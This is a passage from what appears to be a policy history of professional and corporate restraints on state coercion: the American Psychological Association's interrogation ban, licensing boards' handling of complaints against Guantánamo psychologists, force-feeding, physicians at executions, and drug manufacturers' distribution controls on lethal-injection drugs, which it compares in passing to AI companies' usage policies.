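The association's leaders changed course only after James Risen, a *New York Times* reporter, published their correspondence with the government in a book. The book led the board to commission the Hoffman report. Several senior officials lost their jobs over the report, which was published in July 2015. The council met in Toronto a month later and passed a ban by 157 votes to 1, with six abstentions and one recusal, according to the email to members published as the American Psychological Association's *COR Action Regarding Interrogations* (2015). Just Security's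 *What, exactly, does yesterday's American Psychological Association resolution prohibit?* reported that the margin stunned even the proposal's supporters. KPBS's *Psychology Group Votes To Ban Members From Taking Part In Interrogations* (2015) identified the one opponent as Larry James, the former Guantánamo psychologist who had sat on the PENS task force.

Under the resolution, psychologists may not "conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" any national security interrogation for a military or intelligence body or its contractors. They also may not advise on conditions of confinement that could help such an interrogation. The ban does not cover ordinary police interrogations and domestic detention where the Constitution protects the detainee.

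The council also stopped relying on the government for several definitions. The association would now define cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by the UN Convention Against Torture, without the reservations the United States had attached in 1994 and the Bush administration had used to justify harsh methods. The UN Committee Against Torture and the UN special rapporteur on torture would determine which detention sites violated international law; the 2008 referendum had not said who would decide this. Psychologists at those sites could treat only military personnel, unless they worked for an independent third party to protect human rights.

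The resolution still had one of the referendum's weaknesses. It was "not enforceable", according to the email to members, because it did not amend the Ethics Code. The council asked the Ethics Committee to consider how to make it enforceable.

### What the military did

In December 2015 General John Kelly, whose command oversaw Guantánamo, ordered psychologists out of most work with detainees. Risen (2015), in *Pentagon Curbs Use of Psychologists With Guantánamo Detainees*, reported that the prison had been using six psychologists at a time. They stopped watching interviews and commenting to the military on detainees' behaviour, and they left the unit that provided detainees' mental health care. Psychiatrists, nurses and Navy medical orderlies took over that care, while psychologists continued to treat the troops.

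Kelly's spokeswoman explained that the psychologists were bound by their professional organisations' guidelines and that the general would not put their credentials at risk. Many states use the association's Ethics Code in licensing psychologists, and officials feared that those who broke the new rules could lose their licences. The association had told its members that the ban was not enforceable, so this threat was apparently weaker than it looked, or at least uncertain. But a commander who had to staff a prison with volunteers had little reason to risk their licences to find out.

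The ban clearly caused the withdrawal. Kelly's order came four months after the vote and cited the new rules, and senior officials then tried to get the rules changed. Brad Carson, the acting under secretary of defense for personnel, urgently asked to speak to the association. He was mainly worried about losing psychologists who treated detainees. Ellen Garrison, a policy adviser at the association, told him the association would not change the policy to give the Pentagon what it wanted.

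But very little interrogation remained for the ban to affect. President Barack Obama had ended the harsh programmes in 2009, and by late 2015, according to the same spokeswoman, the prison held only voluntary interviews, when a detainee asked to speak to American staff. The harsh methods therefore ended because of government policy, and the ban led psychologists to leave the work that remained. The department also had less to lose by complying in 2015 than in 2008, when it would have lost advice it still wanted for interrogations. In 2015 it gave up observers at voluntary interviews and a treatment role that other professions could fill.

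The withdrawal did not change the military's wider rules either. Leonard Rubenstein, a critic of medical involvement in interrogation, said in Reuters' *Ethicists say military doctors shouldn't force-feed prisoners* (2016) that the directives allowing health professionals to take part remained in force throughout the military. The association had affected only the use of psychologists at Guantánamo. If the military resumed interrogations there, its rules would still let it look for advisers elsewhere.

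### Whether a ban removes the people who restrain abuse

Defenders of the psychologists' role had argued since 2005 that a psychologist in the room could stop an interrogator from going too far. The career of Michael Gelles, another member of the PENS task force, partly supports this argument. As chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, he advised on interrogations in Afghanistan, Guantánamo and Iraq. National Security Archive's *Dr. Michael Gelles* (2007) relates that the increasingly coercive tactics at Guantánamo alarmed him in 2002. He and the senior agent of a criminal investigation task force took their concerns to the head of their service, and eventually to Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel. A ban like the 2015 one would have kept Gelles out of that work, and he might never have learned about the tactics.

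Critics of the psychologists' role could reply that Gelles had another chain of command to turn to. He worked for criminal investigators who reported to their own director, outside the command that wanted intelligence from the prisoners. The consultants on Guantánamo's own team worked within that command. In September 2002 they and several interrogators flew to Fort Bragg for four days of training based on the military's courses in resisting interrogation. The team's psychiatrist later told Army investigators that there was "a lot of pressure to use more coercive techniques" because the prisoners were not giving information.

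A psychologist's presence may also have made abuse easier to authorise. Risen reported that the Justice Department could declare the CIA's programme legal partly because health professionals were monitoring it for safety. Even a psychologist who sincerely wanted to protect the prisoner would have helped supply that justification. When the Pentagon issued its 2006 rules, some critics told the Los Angeles Times that interrogators may use harsher tactics with medical advice than without it (*Pentagon Limits Medical Role in Questioning*).

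The critics have the better argument where the psychologist's job is to help the interrogation succeed. Soldz complained in CounterPunch that the association's leaders had offered little evidence that psychologists were uniquely able to prevent abuse, and one naval psychologist's protest cannot show how often others would do the same. The protest does suggest that independent observers are useful, and the association's rules make an exception for psychologists working at a prohibited site for a human rights body. However, the military did not admit such psychologists to Guantánamo, so the exception had no effect there.

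### Attempts to loosen the ban

In January 2016 the Pentagon wrote to the association, warning that the ban could hurt the recruitment and retention of military psychologists, according to ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations*. It also asked the association to confirm that its views were "a matter of policy, not an ethical mandate". If the association agreed, military psychologists would have less reason to fear for their licences, and Kelly would have less reason to withdraw psychologists. The Coalition for Ethical Psychology's *Coalition Responds to DoD Letter to APA* described the letter as an attempt to undo the policy.

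That summer the council's agenda included a proposal to let psychologists treat detainees, which The Colorado Independent's *Do No Harm* (2016) attributed to the Pentagon's "indirect urging". Aalbers complained that hardly any ordinary members knew about it. Carll reported in an association division's newsletter that the council postponed the question. At the same meeting, the council added a definition of torture to Standard 3.04 of the Ethics Code, which forbids psychologists to take part in torture. The torture ban was therefore enforceable, while the broader ban on interrogations remained a policy.

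The American Psychological Association restated the ban after an article alleged that American "psychological experts" were interrogating detainees on a ship off Yemen. Defense Department officials had denied that the military was involved in interrogating Yemenis on any ship.

In August 2018 the military psychologists returned with a proposal to let members work at sites like Guantánamo "in a health care role". This time the association's board supported them, according to Ferguson, who attended the council. Sally Harvey, who co-wrote the proposal, argued that detainees who wanted psychological treatment should be able to get it. Her argument had merit, because the ban had removed the military's psychologists and the military would not let in independent ones. Opponents replied that men who had survived torture could not trust a psychologist under military command. The Intercept's *Psychologists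 Vote Not to Return to Guantánamo Amid Heated Debate Over Torture* (2018) cited a 2011 report by Stephen Xenakis, a retired Army general, who found that the prison's medical staff routinely failed to diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder.

The opponents also suspected that treatment was only a first step. An earlier memo from the proposal's supporters had asked for psychologists also to take part in "the practice and policy of humane interrogations". In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2018), several rights organisations urged the council to reject the change. The council rejected it by 61 per cent to 33 (Erlich, 2018, *American Psychological Association beats back military psychologists*).

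The ban has survived since then but has not become more prominent. In August 2023 the council approved guidelines for operational psychology, the branch that supports military, intelligence and police work. Eidelson, a critic who had commented on a draft, wrote in *The American Psychological Association Takes Another Step—Backward* (2023) that the interrogation ban was still in force but that the chair of the drafting group refused to mention it. A psychologist who read only the guidelines could miss the most important restriction on the job. All 12 members of the drafting group had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA or in law enforcement.

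The association is also rewriting its Ethics Code. A draft keeps the torture ban and the human rights sentence from 2010, but the section containing them, on professional responsibility, has no ban on national security interrogations (American Psychological Association, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct*, 2024). The association received more than 2,650 comments on the draft (American Psychological Association, 2025), and its drafters were still presenting a "current draft" at the annual convention in August 2026 (American Psychological Association, *Ethics Committee Presents*). The interrogation ban remains council policy, and the *February 2026 Council Meeting Highlights* (American Psychological Association, 2026) list no change to it.

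## Who punishes a breach: licensing boards, force-feeding and executions

The American Psychological Association eventually banned its members from national security interrogations, but a ban deters only people who expect a penalty for breaking it. Professional associations and state licensing boards can impose penalties. Specialty boards, which are private bodies that certify doctors in one field, can also punish a doctor by withdrawing certification. No law requires this certification, but most hospitals want it. Courts can order a licensing board to act or rule that it has exceeded its authority.

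These bodies depend on one another. The Psychological Association could automatically expel a member whom a state board had disciplined, and it could pause its own case while a board considered the same conduct. An accused professional might therefore escape every penalty because each body was waiting for another or thought it was another's job to act. This is roughly what happened when the accused worked for the government.

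### Complaints to the Psychological Association

The association had largely stopped punishing its members by the time anyone complained about interrogations. Its Ethics Committee investigated about 50 cases a year in the late 1990s but only two a year by 2015, according to that year's review by Hoffman and colleagues, which Stephen Behnke and Larry James are contesting in court. The board had hired Behnke in 2000 to run a gentler ethics office, and it also began letting accused members resign, which ended their cases.

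An investigation consisted of reading whatever the complainant and the accused sent in. The rules allowed investigators to question witnesses, but none could remember ever conducting an interview. Behnke promised reporters and members that the office would investigate thoroughly, but he told Hoffman's team that protecting the public was the job of the state licensing boards.

One early complaint got further because there was a videotape. In 2001 a lawyer for Daniel King, a Navy petty officer suspected of spying, filed the complaint against Michael Gelles, the Navy psychologist who later objected to the tactics at Guantánamo. King had asked for a psychiatrist after weeks of interrogation. Gelles came instead, told King he was there to help, and did not tell him he was being filmed. Gelles responded that King was not his patient and that he was only assessing whether King was suited to hypnosis.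 The office brought formal charges in 2002, although Hoffman and his colleagues found that Behnke tried to stop the case. The committee apparently found no violation.

The complaints about Guantánamo and the CIA never reached that stage. In September 2005 a woman named Gadberry filed a complaint, based on published articles, against James Mitchell, a retired Air Force psychologist who had helped design the CIA's "enhanced" interrogation programme. The membership records listed three men called James Mitchell, and nobody checked whether one of them was the man in the news, as one was. Behnke told Gadberry that the case would be difficult without specific evidence, although he had written Mitchell's name in his notes at the PENS meeting that June. Nine months later Mitchell resigned from the association, which could no longer discipline him. He said that he had not known about the complaint,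 and Hoffman's team found no sign that anyone had warned him.

James was in charge of the psychologists at Guantánamo in early 2003. Trudy Bond, an Ohio psychologist, complained in December 2007 that those under his command had taken part in abuse. The consultant who reviewed her complaint did not read the government and Red Cross documents she cited, because she had not attached them and the newspaper websites that carried them charged for access. After 15 days, he recommended closing the case. He wrote that Bond had provided no evidence that James ever used isolation or sensory deprivation, although under the rules the only question was whether the alleged conduct would be a breach if proved.

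The case against John Leso, an Army psychologist who joined Guantánamo's interrogation consultants in 2002, lasted about seven years. Leso and a psychiatrist, Paul Burney, wrote a memo that proposed three levels of pressure. The harshest included daily 20-hour interrogations, strict isolation and a day without food each week. They also warned that such methods were likely to produce inaccurate information and could do lasting harm. According to an interrogation log, Leso suggested a swivel chair to stop one prisoner, Mohammed al-Qahtani, from staring at one spot.

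Leso told the association that the law prevented him from discussing interrogations. The Army's Surgeon General wrote in his support that two senior Army psychologists had reviewed the records and found nothing unethical. The letter named a military lawyer who could answer questions, but nobody at the association contacted him. The ethics office closed the case on December 31, 2013, without sending it to the full Ethics Committee. It said it could consider only behaviour directly attributable to Leso, so its reviewers set aside entries in the interrogation log and in meeting minutes that mentioned the consultation team without naming him. But the office's memo recommending closure counted an Army report in his favour, even though that report did not name him either.

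The reviewers had some reason to be cautious. Leso was at the start of his career and had not asked for the assignment, the association had no interrogation policy in 2002, and he had argued for building rapport with prisoners. These are better reasons for a light penalty than for never holding a hearing. The official who recommended closing the case also wrote that sleep deprivation, isolation and withholding food might not be abusive, depending on their duration and intensity, although the association had been telling the public that its rules on such methods were strict.

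### What the licensing boards and courts decided

The ethics office paused the Leso case in 2010 because it expected the licensing authorities in New York, where Leso held his licence, to have more power to investigate. But those authorities had already declined to investigate a complaint filed that July by the Center for Justice and Accountability, a human rights group, on behalf of Steven Reisner, one of the association's leading critics. Three weeks after the complaint, the state's disciplinary office replied that Leso's work at Guantánamo was not the practice of psychology, so the professional rules did not apply. The group objected that the work met the legal definition, and that Leso had presented himself as a psychologist, which requires a licence in New York.

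The Defense Department had made a similar distinction in its 2006 policy, which Leso quoted in his own defence. The policy said that interrogation consultants did not have patients. By this reasoning, a psychologist answers to the licensing board for using his training to help someone, but not for using it against a prisoner.

Reisner asked a state court to order an investigation of Leso. Justice Saliann Scarpulla told him at the hearing, "My sensibility is with you," but she did not think the law was with him (Klasfeld, 2011). She dismissed the case in August 2011, ruling that Reisner had no standing to sue because he had not been Leso's patient. She also found that nothing in state education law guaranteed a formal investigation of every complaint (New York Times, 2011).

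James held a licence in Louisiana and later in Ohio. By early 2011 the two states' boards had declined three times to act against him, according to CBS News' *Ohio Board Won't Pursue Guantanamo Abuse Claim*. The last complaint, filed in Ohio in July 2010, was 50 pages long and came with more than 1,000 pages of documents, Courthouse News reported. It alleged that James had watched an interrogator and three guards force a nearly naked prisoner to wear women's underwear, and had intervened only when he feared someone might get hurt. James has written that the Army sent him to Guantánamo to clean up abuses. He also pointed out that no detainee, guard or psychologist had claimed to have seen him do anything wrong.

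The Ohio board replied after about seven months that it was "unable to proceed to formal action" and gave no reason. The complainants asked a court to make it proceed. In their filing, published by Harvard Law School (2011), they say that the board met them once and asked no relevant questions. The school's human rights clinic helped represent them.

In Louisiana, Bond sued the board after it refused to investigate. A later ruling by the Louisiana Court of Appeal (2021) cites her case for the principle that a member of the public cannot challenge the board's decision without an interest distinct from everyone else's. Under Louisiana Revised Statutes' *State board of examiners; organization; duties; meetings; fees* (2006), the board had only a year to start proceedings once it knew, or should have known, about the conduct, even though the government may release the records needed to build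 a case years later or not at all.

The Texas complaint against Mitchell had more support. *Letter turns up heat on psychologist* (Welsh-Huggins, 2010) reported that the Psychological Association wrote to the Texas board in July 2010 calling the alleged conduct "patently unethical", and that this was its first letter of the kind. The letter also said the association would expel any member who had done such things, according to Newsday's *Psychologists group backs sanctions in torture claim*. But Mitchell had resigned from the association in 2006, while it was failing to act on Gadberry's complaint.

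The Texas board scheduled a hearing, which meant it had found probable cause, the complainant's lawyer told The Texas Tribune. Mitchell had said he was not free to discuss any work for the CIA. In February 2011 the board heard him in a closed session, without the complainant, and dismissed the case for lack of evidence, according to an Associated Press report quoted by the blogger Valtin (2011). Valtin also noted that the CIA had set up a $5 million fund for the legal defence of Mitchell and his business partner.

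The government did not need to order any of these boards to drop a case, because it held the records and secrecy rules kept the accused from answering questions. In addition, the disciplinary system was built for patients who complain about their own therapists. A prisoner at Guantánamo could hardly file a complaint in Ohio, and the courts would not let another psychologist act in his place.

### Force-feeding at Guantánamo

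Medical ethicists use the term "dual loyalty" for a conflict between a clinician's duty to a patient and an obligation to someone else, such as an employer or the state. Interrogation consultants could claim to have no patients, but for the doctors and nurses who dealt with hunger strikers, the prisoner in the restraint chair was a patient.

More than 100 of Guantánamo's 166 prisoners were refusing food at the height of a hunger strike in 2013. Medical staff fed about 40 of them liquid nutrition through a tube passed down the nose into the stomach. The Declaration of Malta, which the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted in 1991 and tightened in 2006, requires doctors to find out in private whether a hunger striker is mentally competent and refusing food freely. If both are true, they must respect his decision, and force-feeding him is "never ethically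 acceptable".

In April 2013 the president of the American Medical Association, Jeremy Lazarus, wrote to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel that force-feeding competent prisoners violated the profession's core values. He did not threaten the military's doctors with any penalty. The World Medical Association could not have punished them, because its members are associations rather than individual doctors.

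The Defense Department said it force-fed prisoners to preserve life. Its policy allowed treatment without consent to prevent death or serious harm, if medical staff judged it necessary and the prison's commander approved. Federal prisons had similar rules. The argument is serious because a government that locks people up is responsible for keeping them alive, and a prisoner may be refusing food under pressure from other prisoners. In 2014 a federal appeals court held in *Aamer v. Obama* that the prisoners could challenge force-feeding in court, but it declined to stop the practice, citing the government's interests in preserving life and keeping order.

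George Annas, Sondra Crosby and Leonard Glantz argued the opposite in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. They wrote that a hunger strike is a political protest rather than a suicide attempt, and they urged military doctors to refuse to force-feed prisoners. Whether consent or survival should come first is a real ethical disagreement. But to discipline a Navy doctor for force-feeding, a licensing board would have had to punish a practice that the federal courts allowed.

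In July 2014 a Navy nurse, a lieutenant with about 18 years' service, refused to continue force-feeding prisoners. His refusal became public after one of the hunger strikers, Abu Wa'el Dhiab, told his lawyer about it. The Navy sent the nurse back to the United States and considered a court-martial. It decided against one but ordered him to show a board of officers why he should stay in the Navy, which could have ended his career shortly before he qualified for a pension. The American Nurses Association supported him publicly, and the Navy dropped the proceedings in 2015.

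The nurse's refusal did not stop the force-feeding, because other staff continued it. He followed the ethical rule and nearly lost his career, while no licensing board is known to have disciplined the colleagues who broke it. In 2015 the Defense Health Board, which advises the Defense Department, recommended excusing health professionals from procedures that violate their profession's ethics. This would have protected nurses who objected, but the military could still have used willing staff to force-feed the prisoners.

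### Doctors at executions

The American Medical Association has opposed doctors' participation in executions since 1980. Its code forbids them to start intravenous lines, prescribe or give the lethal drugs, supervise the people who do, or monitor the prisoner's vital signs. A doctor may certify the death after someone else has declared it. Most American doctors do not belong to the association, and expulsion would have very little effect on those who do.

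Many doctors did not know the rule existed. Neil Farber and colleagues surveyed 1,000 practising US physicians for a study published in 2000. Of the 482 who replied, 80 per cent thought it acceptable for a doctor to do at least one of eight things that the association prohibits at executions, and 34 per cent accepted all eight. In a second survey of 1,000, published in 2001, the researchers asked what doctors would do themselves. Of the 413 who replied, 41 per cent were willing to do at least one of the prohibited things, and a quarter were willing to do five or more. Only 3 per cent knew of any guidelines on the subject.

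The true share of willing doctors may be well below 41 per cent, because more than half of the doctors in both surveys did not reply, and saying yes on a survey is easier than taking part in an execution. But even a small minority would be enough, since a state needs only one or two doctors.

North Carolina's medical board tried to enforce the association's execution rule. In January 2007 it announced that doctors could be present at an execution but might face discipline for any words or actions that helped carry it out. No other state board had made a breach of the rule punishable, according to American Medical News (2009). A 1909 state law required a physician to attend every execution. Corrections officials sued the board in March 2007, saying its threat had made it impossible to find a willing physician (American Medical News, 2007). *NC executions could resume* (Orendain, 2009) reported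 that the policy had effectively halted executions in the state.

So one state agency was asking the courts to restrain another. In May 2009 the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for the corrections department. The majority said the policy "directly contravenes the specific requirement of physician presence", according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Boards Ban on Doctor Participation*. Executions did not resume at once because, as the UNC School of Government explained, defence lawyers were also arguing that the state had not properly approved its new execution protocol.

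Under the 1909 law, the state could not legally execute anyone without a doctor, so the doctors' refusal was effective. The court also relied on that law to strike down the penalty. In 2013 the legislature barred licensing boards from disciplining health workers who help at executions, and in 2015 it allowed other medical staff to replace the doctor who monitors the prisoner.

Other states have similar shield laws. Oregon and Missouri forbid their licensing boards to discipline people for taking part in an execution. Under Georgia's law, giving a lethal injection is not the practice of medicine, much as New York's officials decided that Leso had not been practising psychology. Many states also keep the execution team's names secret, which makes it hard to file a complaint.

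In California, doctors stopped an execution by refusing to take part, even though they faced no threat of punishment. Michael Morales was due to die at San Quentin in February 2006. His lawyers argued that he might be conscious when the painful drugs reached him. A federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, told the state to either use only a barbiturate or have a qualified person make sure that Morales was unconscious. The state found two anaesthesiologists who agreed to attend. Hours before the execution, they learned that they might have to give him more drugs if he woke up, and they withdrew because they considered this unethical.

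Officials then turned to the barbiturate alone, but the judge required a licensed medical professional to inject it. They could not find one in time, and the execution was called off. The doctors' withdrawal stopped the execution that night because a court order prevented the state from replacing them with laypeople. California has not executed anyone since, though other court rulings and, from 2019, the governor's moratorium also account for that. Doctors' leverage shrank in 2008, when the US Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's execution protocol, which did not use an anaesthesiologist.

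### A penalty that the state does not control

In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies anaesthesiologists, announced that it could revoke the certificate of anyone who took part in an execution. An anaesthesiologist without a certificate can still practise legally, but many hospitals will not employ one. The penalty threatens a doctor's ordinary income, which is usually much larger than anything a prison would pay for an execution.

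The North Carolina ruling could not have applied to this penalty. A licensing board has only the powers that the legislature gives it, so a court can find that it exceeded them and lawmakers can take them away. The anaesthesiology board is a private organisation that issues its own certificate and sets the conditions for holding it. A legislature could try to stop hospitals in its own state from taking the loss of a certificate into account, but it would have no authority over hospitals in other states.

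But the threat applies only to anaesthesiologists, so a prison can use paramedics, nurses or doctors from other specialties. The board also has to find out who took part, which state secrecy laws are designed to prevent. It does not appear to have revoked a certificate for taking part in an execution. That could mean that its members are staying away from executions, or that the board does not know which of them attend.

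The professional associations could also expel members without any government's approval. Expulsion was a weak penalty because a member could resign first and keep working. Losing a licence was a greater threat to military doctors and psychologists, since the armed forces require one. Boards in four states had turned down complaints against Leso, James and Mitchell, but the risk to licences still led General Kelly to withdraw psychologists from most work with Guantánamo's detainees in December 2015.

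## When manufacturers refuse to supply: drugs for lethal injection

In 2010 most death penalty states executed prisoners with three drugs, given in turn: an anaesthetic, a drug that paralyses the muscles, and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. Hospitals use such drugs every day. Over the next six years the manufacturers barred their distributors from selling them for executions. This is the closest older parallel to an AI company's usage policy, because the suppliers of a general-purpose product tried to deny a government one lawful use of it.

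### How the companies closed the supply

The usual anaesthetic was sodium thiopental. Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011) reported that 34 of the 35 states with lethal injection used it. Hospira, the only American manufacturer, had halted production and planned to resume it at a plant in Italy. The Italian authorities wanted Hospira to control the drug "all the way to the ultimate end user", according to a company statement quoted in DrBicuspid's *Politics prompt permanent end to U.S. Pentothal production* (2011). Associated Press' *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (2011) reported that Hospira decided it could not guarantee this after talking to its wholesalers. Hospira discontinued the drug in January 2011.

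Hospira had already said that it did not condone executions with thiopental, but prisons kept getting the drug until Italy intervened. The shortage also hurt patients. The American Society of Anesthesiologists complained that thiopental was still "a first-line anesthetic in many cases", according to AORN's *Anesthesiologists "Extremely Troubled" by Sodium Thiopental Shortage*.

Several states turned to pentobarbital, another sedative in the barbiturate family. Its supplier, the Danish company Lundbeck, kept selling it for patients but changed how it distributed the drug. From July 2011 a specialty pharmacy shipped it directly to buyers and refused orders from prisons in states that were carrying out lethal injections, according to Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011). Direct shipping bypassed the wholesalers, where Hospira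 had lost track of its product. Buyers also signed a form promising not to make the drug available for executions or pass it on without Lundbeck's written permission. Even so, The Hindu quoted Lundbeck's chief executive as saying the company "cannot make guarantees", since it had never sold to prisons directly.

In December 2011 the European Union began to require a licence for exporting thiopental, pentobarbital and similar barbiturates. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* (2011) explains that exporters objected to their "involuntary association" with executions, and that the drugs' medical uses ruled out a complete ban. The rule applied to all exporters in the Union, so careful companies would not lose business to less careful competitors there.

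The rule's successor, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2019), also covers what happens after export. A manufacturer can get one licence for repeated shipments to a distributor in a country with the death penalty, provided the distributor has signed a binding agreement to keep the drugs out of executions. The regulation therefore makes a private agreement a condition of the right to export. The licensing system is still in force. In 2024 member states refused two applications under the regulation, which also covers restraints and riot equipment. One was to export pentobarbital to Israel (European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025)).

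Pfizer, which had bought Hospira in 2015, announced its own distribution controls in May 2016. It would sell seven products only to selected buyers who agreed not to resell them for executions, and government buyers had to certify that the drugs were for patient care. Pfizer also promised to monitor distribution and act on breaches, *America* reported. More than 20 American and European companies already had such controls, according to ABA Journal's *Pfizer bans use of its drugs in executions through distribution controls*. Lain (2026) writes in *Lethal Injection Then and Now* that Pfizer closed the last legal route to the big manufacturers' drugs.

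These promises bound the firms that made them. A manufacturer could cut off a wholesaler that sold to a prison, and no wholesaler would want to lose Pfizer's business over a few vials. But a prison that bought from a wholesaler had often made no promise to the manufacturer.

### How states found other supplies

At first, states bought the drugs abroad. Dream Pharma, a London company, supplied six states until Britain banned such sales in 2011, according to the ACLU. Nebraska bought thiopental from India. American regulators had not approved these imports, and in March 2011 federal drug agents seized Georgia's stock. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to keep unapproved thiopental out of the country, and in 2015 the agency stopped shipments to Texas and Arizona. In 2019 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the FDA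 had no authority over drugs meant for lawful executions.

States also changed their drugs. Oklahoma had switched to pentobarbital by the time Hospira left the market, and Ohio then announced that it would use pentobarbital alone (Death Penalty Information Center, 2011). After Lundbeck restricted that drug, some states tried midazolam, a sedative not on the European list. In 2014, Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes to die in Oklahoma after receiving midazolam, and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours in Arizona.

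Supporters of the death penalty have used such cases to argue against the restrictions. In a 2015 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether judges should tolerate a "guerilla war against the death penalty" that kept states from getting drugs that cause little pain. His concern is partly justified, because the restrictions did push states towards worse drugs, but the states chose to use those drugs rather than wait.

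Missouri planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, a very common surgical anaesthetic, in October 2013. Governor Jay Nixon called off the execution after warnings that the European Union might restrict exports of the drug, which would have hurt hospitals across the country. The threat worked because so many patients needed propofol. But in November Missouri executed another prisoner with pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy.

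Compounding pharmacies mix drugs to order, usually for individual patients. The FDA does not approve compounded drugs, and a pharmacy that starts from raw ingredients can avoid a manufacturer's sales terms because it doesn't need the finished product. Texas has depended on compounded pentobarbital since 2013, and the federal government used it for 13 executions in 2020 and 2021. In 2015 the American Pharmacists Association discouraged its members from supplying drugs for executions, but governments need only a few willing pharmacists, just as they need only a few willing doctors.

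Many states keep the names of their execution drug suppliers secret to protect the suppliers from threats and boycotts. In 2013 a Texas pharmacy asked the state to return its pentobarbital after the pharmacy's name became public, saying that officials had promised confidentiality. Texas kept the drug, and in 2015 its legislature made suppliers' identities confidential. Secrecy also weakens the manufacturers' controls, because a company that does not know which wholesaler supplied a prison cannot cut that wholesaler off.

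In January 2024 Alabama executed a prisoner without drugs by making him breathe nitrogen through a mask until he died from lack of oxygen. It was the first such execution anywhere, and UN experts likened the method to torture, according to AFP's *Lethal Injection, Nitrogen, Firing Squads* (2026). Three large gas companies, Airgas, Air Products and Matheson, have said they will not supply nitrogen for executions. However, nitrogen makes up 78 per cent of the air, industry uses it widely, and Alabama does not name its supplier. By the end of 2025 Alabama and Louisiana had executed eight people this way. A federal appeals court sent a challenge to Alabama's method back to a lower court for further study (Boone, *What to know about the evolution of execution methods in the US*, 2026).

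Firing squads avoid the supply problem almost entirely, and South Carolina executed three prisoners this way in 2025. Greene (2026), in *Are Firing Squad Executions Seeing a Revival in the U.S.?*, attributes officials' renewed interest in the method to botched injections as well as supply problems.

### The companies go to court

Arkansas scheduled eight executions over eleven days in April 2017 because one of its drugs was about to expire. It had bought the paralysing drug, vecuronium bromide, from the distributor McKesson. Pfizer, which made it, told McKesson that the sale broke their distribution agreement. McKesson then sued the state to get the drug back, which amounted to ten boxes according to Courthouse News.

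McKesson alleged that the prison department had led it to believe the order was for a "legitimate medical purpose" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Arkansas executions*). According to FindLaw, the salesman testified that the official who placed the order never told him it was for lethal injections. Two other manufacturers, Fresenius Kabi and West-Ward, filed a brief supporting the prisoners' own lawsuit (Mukherjee, 2017).

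Two county judges, one after the other, barred Arkansas from using the drug. McKesson moved to withdraw its first suit when a federal judge stopped all the executions, and sued again when an appeals court let them proceed, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices clear stops on lethal drug* (2017). On April 20 the state supreme court suspended the second county judge's order. Arkansas executed four men that month, and courts blocked the other four executions for separate reasons.

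McKesson's suit continued after the executions, and in July a judge rejected the state's claim of immunity; the state's lawyer had argued that McKesson "made a mistake but cannot unwind the transaction" (Press Herald). By then Arkansas did not have enough drugs to execute anyone else. The suit had not prevented any of the four executions, but the state had executed nobody else by April 2026.

A similar suit in Nevada succeeded. The state planned to execute Scott Dozier in July 2018 with three drugs, including midazolam made by Alvogen, which had warned states in writing not to use its products in executions. Alvogen said Nevada had bought the drug through a distributor without disclosing its purpose. Hours before the execution, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred the state from using the midazolam. She later extended the order, finding that Alvogen was likely to prove Nevada had bought the drug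 in bad faith. Hikma and Sandoz, which made the other two drugs, joined the litigation. Dozier killed himself in prison in January 2019, and in 2020 Nevada settled with the companies and agreed to return the drugs.

In the Nevada case, Alvogen had no contract with the prison department, and a buyer acting in good faith can often keep goods that a distributor should not have sold. The case therefore depended on whether Nevada had known about the restriction, and Alvogen's letters helped show that it had.

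Nebraska's secrecy made such a claim harder to bring. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017) reported that Pfizer had asked the state that year to return drugs it believed were its own. In August 2018 Fresenius Kabi sued to stop an execution there, but the state would not say who had made its drugs, so the company had to infer from details such as the size of the vials that some were its own. A federal judge refused to intervene, reasoning that two of the drugs would soon expire and that a delay would in effect nullify a death penalty that Nebraska's voters had restored in 2016. The execution went ahead four days later.

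### How much the restrictions reduced executions

The yearly counts come from Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026).

| Years | US executions in each year, in order |
| --- | --- |
| 1997–2001 | 74, 68, 98, 85, 66 |
| 2002–2006 | 71, 65, 59, 60, 53 |
| 2007–2011 | 42, 37, 52, 46, 43 |
| 2012–2016 | 43, 39, 35, 28, 20 |
| 2017–2021 | 23, 25, 22, 17, 11 |
| 2022–2025 | 18, 24, 25, 47 |

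Executions fell from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, before Hospira left the market, and then to 11 in 2021. About 60 per cent of the fall therefore came before the companies cut off the supply. The pandemic also contributed to the low figures for 2020 and 2021.

Courts were also sentencing fewer people to death, with 23 new sentences in 2025 compared with 325 in 1986, the peak year. Appeals take so long that a drop in sentences reduces executions only many years later. But 2,024 people were still on death row in October 2025, so a shortage of condemned prisoners cannot explain why some states stopped executions. Eleven states have abolished the death penalty in the last 20 years, and others have suspended executions.

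In *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*, Berger (2020) attributes much, but not all, of the decline to problems with lethal injection. He cites a count of twelve states where problems such as drug shortages, botched executions and litigation had put executions on hold. But some states kept executing people regularly, so it was still possible to get the drugs. He suggests that officials had little reason to go to great lengths to find them where public support for the death penalty was only modest.

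Scholars also disagree about who was responsible. Gibson and Lain (2015) argue that European governments imposed their opposition to the death penalty through the drug market. Berger replies that companies, investors, doctors, regulators and activists acted mostly separately and for their own reasons. The Hospira case supports Gibson and Lain, since the company's objection achieved little until Italy acted. Pfizer fits Berger's account better, because it was an American company protecting its reputation as a maker of medicines.

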